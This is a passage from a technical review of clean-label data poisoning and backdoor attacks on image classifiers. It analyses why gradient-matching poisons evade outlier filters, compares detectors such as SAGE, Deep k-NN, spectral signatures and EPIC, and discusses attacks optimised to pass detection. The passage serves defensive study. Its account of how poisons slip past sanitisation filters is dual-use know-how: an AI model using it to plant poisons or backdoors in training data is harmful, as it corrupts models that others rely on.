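Σₖ Σⱼ (rₖ hⱼ)(r′ₖ h′ⱼ) = (r · r′)(h · h′).

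By the same rule, the length of each gradient is the length of its error vector times the length of its feature vector. Dividing gives

cosine between the gradients = cos(r, r′) × cos(h, h′).

*When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for tabular data, proves the same factorisation and extends it to batches, where the dot product becomes a weighted sum over all pairs of examples. Both factors take little computation to obtain, and *Gradient-Matching Coresets for Rehearsal-Based Continual Learning* (2022) notes that computing last-layer gradients takes essentially no more computation than running the image through the network.

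Feature collision drives both cosines to 1, but an attacker who only wants to align the gradient can change the error vector and leave the features roughly unchanged.

### An example with three classes

Suppose there are three classes: the adversarial class, the target's true class and one other. For the target, a clean network predicts probabilities of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, in that order. With the adversarial label, the target's error vector is (−0.95, 0.90, 0.05). The adversarial label is the correct one for the base examples, and the table compares some possible predictions for them.

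| Image | Predicted probabilities | Error vector | Length | Cosine with the target's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, adversarial label | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | (−0.95, 0.90, 0.05) | 1.31 | 1 |
| Base example | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| Same image, slightly altered | (0.80, 0.18, 0.02) | (−0.20, 0.18, 0.02) | 0.27 | 0.999 |
| A more confident alternative | (0.99, 0.009, 0.001) | (−0.01, 0.009, 0.001) | 0.013 | 0.999 |

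The altered image's error vector points in almost exactly the same direction as the target's. If the adversarial class is "dog" and the target is a cat, the altered image shows a dog, and the network assigns it an 80% probability of being a dog and an 18% probability of being a cat. Any set of dog photographs contains some like that, so a detector that removed this image would also remove many clean ones.

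The image doesn't have to be ambiguous. For any image, the error vector's entry for the labelled class is minus the missing probability, and its other entries divide that probability among the wrong classes. The vector's direction therefore depends only on how the missing probability is divided, and the total scales its length. About 95% of the target's missing probability is on its true class. The share on that class is 90% for both the altered base example and the confident one in the last row, so their cosines are equal, but the example with more missing probability gives the attacker a longer gradient.

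Probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so with three classes the attacker has to change only two numbers to shift probability towards the target's true class in this way. The adversarial class's lead over the target's true class falls from 2.9 to 1.5, and its lead over the other class rises from 2.9 to 3.7. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, and moving them within a two-dimensional plane can produce both changes. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10 there are nine differences, so at most nine directions matter. Clean images of a class also vary along these directions, since some dogs look more like cats than others do.

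### How much the error vector can contribute

The factorisation also limits how much an attacker can gain by redirecting the doubt. The error cosine was already 0.89 before the attack and cannot exceed 1. If the base example's features have a cosine of 0.6 with the target's, the last-layer cosine rises only from 0.53 to at most 0.60. To raise it further, the attacker must change the features, as feature collision does.

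But the attacker only needs poisons that pull in the right direction strongly enough to outweigh the clean images, which does not require a close match. A longer gradient helps. In the example, if the features stay fixed, the component of the base example's last-layer gradient along the target's grows about two and a half times, mostly because the gradient gets longer. The gradient-matching objective does not directly reward a longer total gradient, so the extra length is a side effect of making the model less sure of the right class.

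Some alignment is also present in clean data. The error vectors of any two images with the same label have a dot product of at least zero, because both are negative or zero at that label and positive or zero everywhere else. A ResNet-18's features are also never negative, since they are averages of values taken after the network has set all negative ones to zero. Every clean image of the adversarial class therefore has a last-layer gradient with a cosine of zero or more with the mislabelled target's. In ordinary training, images of the target's true class have an opposing effect that outweighs this one. A poison is hard to pick out because its gradient is only slightly more aligned with the target's than those of its clean neighbours.

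### The freedom in the earlier layers

Geiping and colleagues' objective covers the parameters of every layer. The CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, with only about 5,000 in the last layer. The dot product of two full gradients is the sum of each layer's dot product, so an attacker can raise the total by improving the match in any layer.

A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Its gradient combines the activations from below with the error signals from above, summed over all positions. The attacker can change where and how strongly an image activates the network's middle layers. The later layers condense this activity into 512 numbers, and quite different patterns can produce nearly the same 512, so a detector that uses only those numbers misses the differences.

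A small share of the parameters can still account for a large share of the gradient. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* relies on an earlier finding that the gradient at the last layer's input captures most of the variation in gradient length between examples. That finding is about the gradient's length, not its direction, so it doesn't show how much of the poisons' alignment comes from the earlier layers. The algebra shows that the attacker could keep the poisons' features ordinary, but whether they are ordinary in practice has to be measured.

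### What an outlier filter catches

Geiping and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test whether the poisons stand out in feature space. They used an unusually large budget, poisoning 4% of the training images, with ε of 16. All 2,000 poisons came from one class of 5,000 images, so if a filter picked images from that class at random, about 40% of its picks would be poisons. The figures below are averages over six attacks.

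| Share of the class removed | Poisons removed by the outlier filter | Poisons removed by chance | Poisons left in the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (500 images) | 248 | 200 | 1,752 of 4,500 |
| 20% (1,000 images) | 467 | 400 | 1,533 of 4,000 |

The filter found a weak signal. Poisons made up 40% of the class, but 50% of the 500 most suspicious images and 44% of the next 500. Removing the first 500 images reduced the poisons' share of the class only to 38.9%, and removing the next 500 reduced it to 38.3%.

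The large budget may have made detection harder. When two in five images of a class are poisons, they pull the class average towards themselves and help define what counts as normal.

*SAGE* reports results at the usual 1% budget for Deep k-NN, which removes images whose label differs from that of their nearest neighbours. With ε at 8, Deep k-NN removed 205 images on average, including 19 of the 500 poisons. It found 39 poisons with ε at 16 and 56 with ε at 22. Removing the same number of images at random would have caught about two, so Deep k-NN did much better than chance, but it still missed 89% to 96% of the poisons. We would expect this from the three-class example. An altered dog image that the network still represents as 80% dog probably still has mostly dogs around it, so its label matches theirs.

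### Attack success after filtering

A filter that misses most poisons could still stop the attack if it removed the ones the attack depends on. Researchers therefore also retrain the model on the filtered data and check whether the target still gets the adversarial label. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* did this on 100 poisoned datasets with ε at 8. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) used 20 datasets with ε at 16, and *SAGE* used 20 at each of three values of ε. All three papers attacked a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a 1% budget. Each cell gives the attack success rate, with test accuracy in brackets. A dash means the paper gives no result.

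| Test | No defence | Deep k-NN | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, ε = 8, 40 epochs | 25% (92.5%) | 21% (91.9%) | 17% (90.1%) | 9% (84.2%) |
| *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, ε = 8, 200 epochs | 45% (95.0%) | – | 10% (93.0%) | 11% (90.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues, ε = 16, 80 epochs | 75% (93.5%) | 75% (93.7%) | – | 45% (87.7%) |
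| *SAGE*, ε = 8, 200 epochs | 75% (94.9%) | 10% (89.7%) | – | – |
| *SAGE*, ε = 16, 200 epochs | 95% (94.9%) | 10% (90.1%) | – | – |
| *SAGE*, ε = 22, 200 epochs | 100% (94.9%) | 5% (89.9%) | – | – |

Some of these results look good for the detectors. In the long training runs, spectral signatures, which removes images that lie far out along the direction in which their class varies most, cut the attack success rate from 45% to 10% and lowered accuracy by two points. With 100 datasets, the drop in success rate is far too large to be chance. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) states that clean-label poisons lie on or near the distribution of legitimate data and so defeat plain spectral filters. The filtering test fits that description of where the poisons lie, but "defeat" is too strong, because the filter stopped more than three quarters of the attacks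 that succeeded without it.

Other results show almost no protection. Deep k-NN left the success rate at 75% in Liu and colleagues' test, the same as without a defence. In the short runs, the success rate fell from 25% to 21% with deep k-NN and to 17% with spectral signatures, but both drops are small enough to be chance.

The tests with 20 datasets give only rough estimates of the attack's success rate. An attack that succeeded 15 times in 20 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 91%. Xu and colleagues found that gradient matching's success varies widely between targets, so the average also depends on which 20 targets the researchers drew. With no defence and the same settings (ε of 8 and 200 epochs), the attack succeeded 45% of the time in one paper and 75% in another.

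The size of ε probably explains part of the contrast. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) test with ε at 16 because, they warn, any defence too easily breaks an attack that uses the smallest changes that still work. At ε of 8, the undefended attack fails more than half the time in the largest test, and many of its successes may be so narrow that losing a modest number of poisons would reverse them. Activation clustering, which splits each class into two clusters and removes the suspicious one, looks much weaker at ε of 16, where the attack still succeeded 45% of the time.

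The same 2021 paper contains a useful check on whether the detectors themselves were working. In transfer learning, where the features are fixed, spectral signatures and activation clustering both reduced the success of Bullseye Polytope from 100% to 0%, and accuracy stayed within a point of the undefended model's. Bullseye Polytope moves its poisons towards the target in feature space, so there was something for them to find. Against gradient matching in training from scratch, the filters protected the model much less than the paper's own training method did, although the researchers had told them the exact number of poisons. (Deep k-NN did badly even against Bullseye Polytope, leaving a success rate of 75%.)

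### Detection or discarded data

A lower attack success rate after filtering doesn't prove that the filter detected the poisons. Filters also discard clean images, often many more than poisons, and losing that data could weaken an attack by itself.

Accuracy roughly indicates how much data a filter removed. Activation clustering lowered accuracy by between four and eight points in the tests above. *SAGE* describes the method as flagging the smaller of the two clusters in each class. Clean classes tend to split fairly evenly, so dropping the smaller cluster from every class without a further check could remove nearly half of the clean data, which would fit the fall in accuracy.

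The pattern is more extreme for Sleeper Agent, the backdoor attack that uses the same gradient-matching objective. In 24 trials by Liu and colleagues, activation clustering reduced the attack's success from 83% to 15%, but test accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. Spectral signatures reduced success to 37% and left accuracy at 90%. The large loss of accuracy with activation clustering means that it badly damaged the training data, so detection alone can't explain the fall in attack success.

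Random deletion, however, does little to gradient matching, which still worked after losing half the data in all five of Geiping and colleagues' ImageNet runs. If the same holds on CIFAR-10, lost data can't easily explain the good result for spectral signatures. Randomly removing 7,500 images, as many as the original recipe removes at this budget, would leave about 425 of the 500 poisons and the same proportion of poison in the data, so it should hardly affect the attack. The drop from 45% to 10% suggests that the images removed mattered more to the attack than a random selection would have.

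This evidence is indirect, because five ImageNet runs are a weak control for a hundred CIFAR-10 runs, and *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* reports success rates and accuracies for the older filters but not how many poisons they removed. A direct test would delete the same number of images from each class at random, retrain on the same poisoned datasets and compare the success rates.

*SAGE* does count the poisons, but its results for Deep k-NN are puzzling. With ε at 16, Deep k-NN removed 225 images and missed 461 of the 500 poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 10% and accuracy fell by almost five points. Removing less than half a percent of the data cannot lower accuracy that much, so the defended models must have differed from the undefended ones in some other way, most likely in how they were trained. Accuracy fell by about four to seven points with every defence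 that *SAGE* tested on gradient matching, no matter how many images the defence removed. Whatever lowered accuracy may also have weakened the attack.

But that can't be the whole explanation. *SAGE* also tested Meta-Sift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the data. Meta-Sift removed slightly more poisons than Deep k-NN at every ε and lost a similar amount of accuracy, yet it left attack success rates of 20%, 40% and 60%, where Deep k-NN left 10%, 10% and 5%. Deep k-NN may have removed the poisons that mattered most. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* estimates that only about 8% of gradient-matching poisons, or 40 out of 500, are effective poisons, the smallest subset that is enough for the attack. But then Deep k-NN should also have helped in Liu and colleagues' test, which used the same ε and budget, and it didn't. Accuracy in that test stayed at its undefended level, which suggests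 that the filtering barely changed the training. The two results still conflict, and neither supports the idea that Deep k-NN finds most of the poisons.

### Two pictures of the same poisons

Alongside the filtering test, Geiping and colleagues plotted each image's distance in feature space from its class average and from the target. The poisons were distributed like clean images and, unlike feature-collision poisons, did not cluster around the target.

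A year later, Geiping and colleagues published plots that seem to contradict this. They again trained a network from scratch on gradient-matching poisons and plotted its features, but this time the poisons formed a cluster opposite the target. Although the poisons did not collide with the target, the group believed the cluster had shifted the decision boundary far enough to put the target on the wrong side.

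Both plots show the victim's features after it had trained on the poisons, but they differ in what the researchers measured. The earlier plot shows distances, which do not depend on direction. For the later plot, the researchers drew a line from the average of the poisoned class to the average of the target's class and recorded each image's position along it. A second axis showed the main variation at right angles to that line, and the height of each point showed the probability of the adversarial class.

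A group can be obvious on one axis and almost invisible in overall distance. Take an invented class whose features are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ in 50 independent directions. Let 2,000 of its 5,000 images be poisons, shifted by 3σ in one of those directions. The poisons pull the class average towards them, so it lies 1.8σ from their own centre and 1.2σ from that of the clean images. The average squared distance from the class average is then

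50σ² + (1.8σ)² ≈ 53.2σ² for a poison, and 50σ² + (1.2σ)² ≈ 51.4σ² for a clean image.

Within each group, the squared distances have a standard deviation of about 10σ², much larger than the difference between the averages. Removing the farthest 10% of the class would catch about 240 poisons, and removing the farthest 20% would catch about 460. The real filter caught 248 and 467. The close agreement is partly luck, since other invented numbers would give similar counts, but it shows that the filter's weak result is compatible with a clear cluster. Someone who knew the right direction could classify 93% of the images correctly by cutting halfway between the two groups.

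The researchers knew which direction to plot because they knew the target. A defender doesn't know the target, its class or the adversarial label, so a defender using spectral signatures has to find the direction from the data. Real classes, unlike the invented one, have large natural differences that can hide that direction.

Whether the poisons stand out also depends on the stage of training. The three-class example describes a clean network, which gives the poison a small probability of belonging to the target's class. The victim then trains on that image with the label "dog" until most of that probability is gone. It presumably learns to treat whatever the poisons have in common as a sign of the adversarial class, which would draw them together in feature space. This would also explain why spectral signatures did better after 200 epochs than after 40, even though the undefended attack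 grew stronger over the same period.

Plots of the features during training fit this account, since they show the poisons moving. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* tracked the effective poisons through a 40-epoch run, projecting the features onto the two directions of greatest variation. At different points in training, these poisons lay within their own class, within the target's class or on the boundary between the two. They may be in any of these places when a detector takes its features at a fixed moment.

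The same paper tried to remove effective poisons without using the features' positions, by dropping the images with the highest loss or the lowest confidence. Both rules discarded many clean images and left too many effective poisons in place. If the network assigns 80% probability to an image's label, its confidence is lower than for most images, but a training set usually contains plenty of clean images with even lower confidence.

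## Better-informed detectors, and attackers who optimise against them

The detectors in those filtering tests had only the suspect dataset and a network that turned its images into features. A later plot by Geiping and colleagues suggested that the poisons can form a clear group in feature space if you know which direction to look in. Some recent detectors use outside knowledge of this kind, and they find far more poisons.

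### A few confirmed poisons

*SAGE*, published in October 2026, starts from a small set of training images that an investigator has verified one by one. On CIFAR-10, this set contains two clean images from each of the ten classes, plus two poisons. The defender compares every other training image with these 22, using features from a separate network trained on CIFAR-100, a companion dataset that has 100 classes and shares no images with CIFAR-10.

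The method needs similar images to lie close together in feature space, so it trains its network to place them there. An ordinary classifier may leave them far apart, because it only has to make its classes separable by flat boundaries. At each training step, 200 CIFAR-100 images serve as references and 600 others as queries. The network predicts a query's label by averaging the references' labels, giving more weight to references whose features point in nearly the same direction as the query's. Reducing the errors in these predictions pulls images of the same class together.

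Detection uses the same weighted average, with "poison" and "clean" in place of the class labels. Let sⱼ be the cosine between the features of the image under examination and those of verified image j. Let gⱼ be 1 if image j is a poison and 0 if it is clean, and let τ be a positive number learned during training. The image's score is

Σ gⱼ exp(τ sⱼ) / Σ exp(τ sⱼ),

which is the share of the total weight that falls on the verified poisons. The defender removes the image if this share is at least one half.

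Suppose the poisons are all pictures of dogs. One dog image has a cosine of 0.8 with the two verified poisons, 0.7 with the two verified clean dogs and 0.2 with the other 18 clean images. With τ at 13, its score is 0.78, so the defender removes it. If the 0.8 and 0.7 were swapped, the score would be 0.21 and the image would stay. A small difference in similarity is therefore enough, provided τ is large. (The paper gives τ as about 13 in one test and 3.5 in another with apparently the same settings. At 3.5 the first image would score only 0.36.)

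The method found an average of 482 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons on CIFAR-10 with ε at 8, 480 at 16 and 496 at 22. It also removed between 330 and 420 clean images. In the same test, Deep k-NN found at most 56 poisons, and EPIC, a filter that works in gradient space, discarded more than 19,000 images. After retraining, the attack succeeded at most 5% of the time, but that rate is hard to interpret because accuracy fell with every defence in this test, for unexplained reasons. The poison counts are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the retraining.

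The poisons evidently share some trace in the features of a network that neither the attacker nor the victim used. *SAGE* doesn't establish what the trace is. The trace could reflect the poisons' effect on training, or just the texture that a bounded perturbation adds to a photograph. Adding random changes of the same size to clean images and running the detector on them would help distinguish between the two explanations.

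Results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where the only attack tested was Bullseye Polytope. The detector found 126 of 250 poisons and removed 61 clean images. The attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, but with 20 trials that is a drop from six successes to two, which could be chance. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 more closely than it resembles Tiny ImageNet, so the features may have transferred less well. Performance may decline on images such as medical scans, according to the paper.

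The defender doesn't need to know the target, the adversarial label or the budget, but does need two confirmed poisons, which are hard to find by inspection. At a budget of 1%, a perfect annotator would have to examine about 200 images on average to find two. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with altered pixels and correct labels. At that rate, annotators would have to examine about 1,400 images to find two, and would presumably flag some clean ones too. The experiments assumed that the verified set had no errors. Investigating a known failure of the model may be a more realistic way to get confirmed poisons.

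The choice of clean images in the verified set also matters. When the researchers drew them at random instead of taking two from each class, the detector needed about five confirmed poisons to find a similar number of the remaining poisons, and it removed 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. The formula suggests that this happens because a random set may contain no clean dog, in which case the verified images most similar to an ordinary dog are the two poisoned dogs.

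### Poisons that resemble the target's class

De Gaspari and colleagues built a detector that needs no verified images but works only in transfer learning. They reason that a successful poison must move towards the target's class, whatever objective the attacker used, and that this movement should be measurable at every depth of the pre-trained network.

They measure it in the batch-normalisation layers, which many image networks use to rescale their internal activity. Each such layer has a number of channels, and each channel is the output of one filter across the whole image. The defender

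1. passes every training image through the network and records the mean and variance of each channel at each of these layers;
2. computes the same statistics over all images with a given label, poisons included, to get a profile of that class;
3. measures how far each image is from each class profile, using cosine distances for the means and variances and adding them up over the layers with chosen weights;
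4. removes any image whose nearest class profile is not that of its own label.

Corrupting a class profile is harder than outvoting the clean neighbours that Deep k-NN relies on. The poisons distort the profile of the class whose label they carry, but the profile of the target's class comes entirely from clean images.

In the small transfer-learning task where Bullseye Polytope had defeated the older detectors, gradient matching got past Deep k-NN in 48% of attacks, spectral signatures in 66% and the new detector in 4%. Test accuracy with the new detector was 89.6%, the same as for a model trained only on clean data, whereas spectral signatures had lowered it to 64.6%. De Gaspari and colleagues repeated the test with a network pre-trained on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with the same ten classes but a somewhat different mix of images. Gradient matching then succeeded in 2% of attacks. Both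 experiments used ships as base examples and frogs as targets, so they give little evidence of how the detector performs on pairs of classes that look more alike.

They also plotted the poisons' statistics. The poisons that worked, including those made by gradient matching, overlapped almost exactly with clean frogs, while the poisons that failed overlapped with clean ships. The factorisation of the last-layer gradient can explain why this signal is clearer than the faint one that outlier filters found when the victim trained from scratch. When the victim changes only the last layer, an attacker who wants close alignment must move the features towards the target. The earlier layers give the attacker more freedom only when the victim trains them too.

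This method requires no information about the attack, but it does require a well-trained network that the poisons haven't affected. De Gaspari and colleagues leave training from scratch to future work.

### Detectors built for a single attack

A defender who knows exactly how an attacker makes poisons can look for side effects of that procedure. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) does this for Beta Poisoning, an attack that lowers the overall accuracy of simple linear classifiers rather than aiming at a particular target. The attack mixes several real images of one class into a new image, adjusts the mixture until it looks as typical of that class as possible, and mislabels it as another class.

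Averaging images of the same class produces images close to the class mean, so these poisons cluster tightly near the mean of a class whose label they don't carry. Gulciftci and Gursoy built four detectors on this observation. One flags images unusually close to their nearest neighbours, the opposite of what an outlier detector does. Another flags images too close to the mean of the other class. A third clusters images by their distance from that mean and flags the cluster nearest the mean. The last compares the majority label among an image's close neighbours with the majority label in a neighbourhood twice as large.

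The detectors based on neighbour distance and on distance to the mean made no errors on handwritten digits or on CIFAR-10. The conditions were favourable, with two classes per task, a poison rate of 20%, and thresholds that the researchers chose to give the best results. The detectors missed poisons when the threshold was too low and flagged clean images when it was too high. The label-comparison detector found nearly all the poisons, but about four in ten of the images it flagged were clean.

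These scores show how easy it can be to detect poisons made by a fixed procedure. They have little bearing on gradient matching, whose objective does not push poisons towards a class mean. Gulciftci and Gursoy leave for future work tests on other attacks and on attackers who try to evade the detectors.

### The price of passing a detector

None of these detectors was tested against an attacker who tried to evade it. An attacker who expects an outlier test can optimise the poisons to pass it, and earlier research on simpler models shows how much this extra constraint weakens the attack.

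Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018), in *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, began with an attack on LASSO, a linear method that selects a small number of useful inputs. The attack maximised damage and nothing else, so it pushed its poisons to the edge of the permitted range, where simple outlier detectors easily found them. The researchers changed the attacker's objective from W, the damage done, to

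W − φΛ(x),

where Λ(x) measures how much of an outlier the poison x is and φ sets how much the attacker cares about that. On three real datasets, the modified poisons usually no longer had the highest outlier scores.

They also did less damage. In a test on artificial data, a single unrestricted poison among 50 clean points lowered the model's accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. When the defender rejected any point too far from its nearest neighbour, a poison that stayed within the limit lowered accuracy only to about 94%. The detector did not remove this poison, but it prevented roughly three quarters of the damage by restricting where the attacker could put it, a benefit that a count of caught poisons would not show.

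Attackers with more poisons can recover much of what they lose. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, attacked linear text classifiers protected by five detectors. These removed points that were far from their class centroid, far from it along the line between the two centroids, far from their neighbours, badly fitted by the model, or outside the main directions of variation in the data. Existing attacks failed against these detectors. Against whichever detector did best, the new attacks, with poisons equal to 3% of the clean data, raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

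One of their attacks is close in spirit to gradient matching. The attacker first chooses a set of bad parameters θ′ and then looks for poisons that pass the detectors and satisfy

Σ ∇L(clean points; θ′) + Σ ∇L(poisons; θ′) = 0,

leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small. In other words, the gradients of the poisons must cancel those of the clean data at θ′. The loss of these linear models is convex, meaning that it has a single valley, so training ends at θ′ from any starting point. The loss of a deep network has no such simple shape, so gradient matching has no comparable guarantee.

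Poisons chosen together can make each other look normal, so a detector designed for independent outliers may miss them. Attackers also depend on correct guesses about the defender. In the experiments, when the defender trained with a different algorithm or loss function than the attacker expected, the detector that removes badly fitted points reduced the damage considerably, but the other detectors still failed.

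Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The attacker could also choose any label for the poisons, which didn't have to look right to a human reader. Clean-label attacks on images are much more constrained, but changing a model's answer on one target is far easier than raising its error rate on everything.

*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, January 2026) extends the same trade-off to models that predict a number instead of a class. Its attack uses a single weight to balance damage against the risk of detection. The attacker doesn't know which defence is in use and optimises against an undefended model. At the stealthiest setting, most of the defences left the model less accurate than it was with no defence. One of them, SEVER, looks for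 outliers in gradient space, so moving a detector out of feature space does not by itself solve the problem.

Here too, stealthier poisons each did less damage, so the attacker needed more of them. In a small artificial example, TRIM, a defence that keeps the points the model fits best, began to fail when about 24% of the data was poison, even though it was given the number of poisons. By then the poisons had pulled the fitted line so far that clean points could have larger errors than the poisons. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose a defence called BayesClean, which rejects points outside a band around the model's predictions and widens the band when the data are less consistent with one another. It did better than most of the other defences once poisons made up more than 20% to 30% of the data, a far larger share than the attacks on image classifiers use.

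For deep networks, the most direct evidence comes from backdoors. Spectral signatures and activation clustering both assume that poisons and clean images form distinct groups in feature space, a property called latent separability. In *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) confirmed that this held for a diverse set of published attacks. They then designed attacks that weaken the link between the trigger and the adversarial label during training and plant the trigger in more varied ways. These attacks reduced the separation, and the detectors that depend on it performed poorly. Latent separability was therefore a property of the attacks tested earlier, and a backdoor can work without it.

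The detection count of 480 out of 500 may not hold against an attacker who expects the detector. *SAGE* discusses such an attacker but includes no experiment. The attacker doesn't know which images the investigator will verify and, without access to the CIFAR-100 network, can't compute the similarities directly. The paper describes more diverse poisons as a more basic threat, because the detector relies on unverified poisons resembling the verified ones. Gradient matching allows some diversity, since its objective constrains only the sum of the gradients. But the poisons must already have plausible labels and pixel changes within ε, so requiring them to be diverse as well would probably weaken them. Frederickson and colleagues measured this kind of weakening for LASSO, and its size matters more to a defender than the detection rate against an unsuspecting attacker.

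### Planted patterns and natural ones

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no detector, however well informed, can distinguish a planted pattern from a natural one without assumptions about the data. They pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. A model trained on this data tended to classify other images as cats when a hat was added to them. The hats had become a backdoor trigger, although an unaltered collection of photographs could easily contain cats in hats.

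Two datasets can be identical down to the last pixel even though an attacker pasted the hats into one and the cats in the other were really wearing them. A detector that works from the data alone must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. More computation or a better network cannot help, because the data don't show how the hats got there.

Some triggers arise without an attacker. ImageNet models tend to predict "tennis ball" when a tennis ball appears in an unrelated picture, and CIFAR-10 models tend to predict "deer" when antlers are added to an image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of most known backdoor attacks in models trained on clean data. A small pattern that controls a model's prediction is therefore a weakness, but it doesn't prove that there was an attack.

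*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a different limit, where an attacker who trains the model can hide a backdoor that is usable only with a secret key, and the model looks exactly like an honestly trained one. The result is about inspecting the finished model and doesn't apply to an attacker who can only alter training data.

Since every detector must assume something, Khaddaj and colleagues looked for an assumption tied to the success of the attack. They call any yes-or-no property of an image a feature, a broader use of the word than the network activations meant so far. Let g(k) be the model's average score for the correct training label on images with a given property, when the training set contains k other images with that property. The property's strength at k is

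g(k + 1) − g(k),

the gain from one more example. They assume that the trigger is the strongest property among those shared by the same number of images. If some other property were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason to flag the attacker's pattern first.

To find the trigger, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and estimated how much each training image affected the score of every other. They then searched for groups of images that strongly raised one another's scores, removed the top 10% of images in most tests, and retrained. In all eight backdoor attacks, accuracy on images with the trigger returned to between 83% and 85%, while clean accuracy fell by about two to three points. Spectral signatures matched this in some cases but left accuracy on images with the trigger at about 13% in two of the attacks.

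The method's assumption failed in one attack that poisoned 5% of the data. Half of the poisons were enough to teach the network the trigger fully, so adding another changed nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. The researchers had to train on smaller subsets before they could detect the strength.

The argument from identical datasets still holds in principle for poisons without a trigger. Clean training sets contain correctly labelled images that happen to push a model towards an error on some test image, and if an attacker produced exactly those images, no detector could identify them from the data. But defenders seldom face that case. Although a photograph of a cat in a hat is ordinary, a camera is very unlikely to produce 500 photographs of dogs whose pixels carry perturbations optimised against a neural network. It is a modest assumption that natural photographs lack such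 perturbations, and the results on CIFAR-10 suggest that detectors can use it. Detection requires some assumption, but the indistinguishability argument does not establish how weak that assumption can be.

The strongest-property assumption is harder to apply to gradient-matching poisons. A backdoor trigger affects every image that contains it, including the poisons themselves, so the poisons raise one another's scores. Gradient-matching poisons are designed to change the network's answer on a single target, which isn't in the training set. Each poison is correctly labelled, so the network may classify it correctly without help from the others. This argument isn't conclusive, because the method also worked on four backdoors with correct labels, where the shared trigger evidently made the poisons easier to classify. Gradient-matching poisons might reinforce one another in the same way if the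 network learns some pattern common to them. Khaddaj and colleagues tested only backdoors. Their definition also allows strength to be measured at a single chosen example, but to measure it at the target, the defender must already know which image the attacker chose.

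## Filtering and limiting training gradients

Most of the detectors described so far compare images by their features. But a poison affects the model only through the gradients it contributes, and the gradient-matching objective contains only gradients. A defender can therefore measure each image's gradient during training instead of its features, and then either remove images with suspicious gradients or keep every image and limit how much any one of them can change the model.

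### Removing images with isolated gradients

*EPIC*, short for Effective Poison Identification, is the filter that *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* introduced. It needs no clean images and no clean network, because the defender runs it during ordinary training on the suspect data. The defender

1. trains the network for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs;
2. computes, for every image, the gradient of its loss with respect to the last layer's input;
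3. chooses a number of medoids in each class, which are images that serve as centres for the others and make up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data in total;
4. assigns every image to the medoid of its class with the closest gradient;
5. permanently removes each medoid that has no other image assigned to it;
6. trains on the remaining images and repeats the filtering at regular intervals, every two epochs in a 40-epoch run and every ten in a 200-epoch run.

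Write uᵢ for the gradient of image i in step 2. The ideal set of medoids S for a class would minimise

Σᵢ min ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖, with the minimum over the medoids j in S,

which is the total distance from the images to their nearest medoids. Finding the best set is computationally infeasible, so the defender builds one greedily, each time adding the image that reduces the total most. This is the facility location problem, in which a company opens warehouses one by one wherever they save its customers the most travel. An image far from all others tends to become a medoid because choosing it eliminates its own large distance, and then no other image is assigned to it.

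With W for the last layer's weights and r for the error vector (the predicted probabilities minus the label), the gradient in step 2 is

u = Wᵀr.

An image's features therefore affect u only through the network's predicted probabilities. The entries of r add up to zero, so with ten classes the u vectors lie in a space of at most nine dimensions. The paper states that differences in u bound the differences between full gradients, up to a constant factor. That cannot be exactly right, because two images with the same label and predicted probabilities have identical u even if their features, and therefore their last-layer gradients, differ.

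In practice, EPIC sorts images by the network's remaining errors. Images that the network has fitted well have u close to zero, so they cluster together. The network still gets isolated images partly wrong, in ways that few other images of their class share.

### A guarantee about training, not about the attack

The paper proves that removing these images does little harm to training. Let L be the loss on the whole training set, and suppose that ½‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ μL(θ) for some positive μ, so that the gradient can vanish only where the loss is zero. Let η be the step size, ρ the largest change that the removals make to the gradient's length, and G an upper limit on that length. After t steps,

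L(θₜ) ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ L(θ₀) + ρ(2G − ρ)/(2μ).

The first term shrinks towards zero as training continues. The second is a floor, which is low if the removed images contributed little to the total gradient.

The published proof accounts for the change in the gradient's length but not in its direction. If ρ is instead the length of the difference between the full gradient and the gradient of the remaining images, the argument works for short enough steps and gives a simpler floor of ρ²/(2μ). The theorem does not show that ρ is small, but in the researchers' measurements, EPIC changed the full gradient less than removing the same number of images at random did.

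The theorem bounds only the loss on the poisoned training set. The target does not appear in that loss, so the theorem gives no guarantee of security. The bound would still hold if the defender removed 40 clean images and left every poison in place. The effect on test accuracy also has to be measured experimentally.

### Why effective poisons might be isolated

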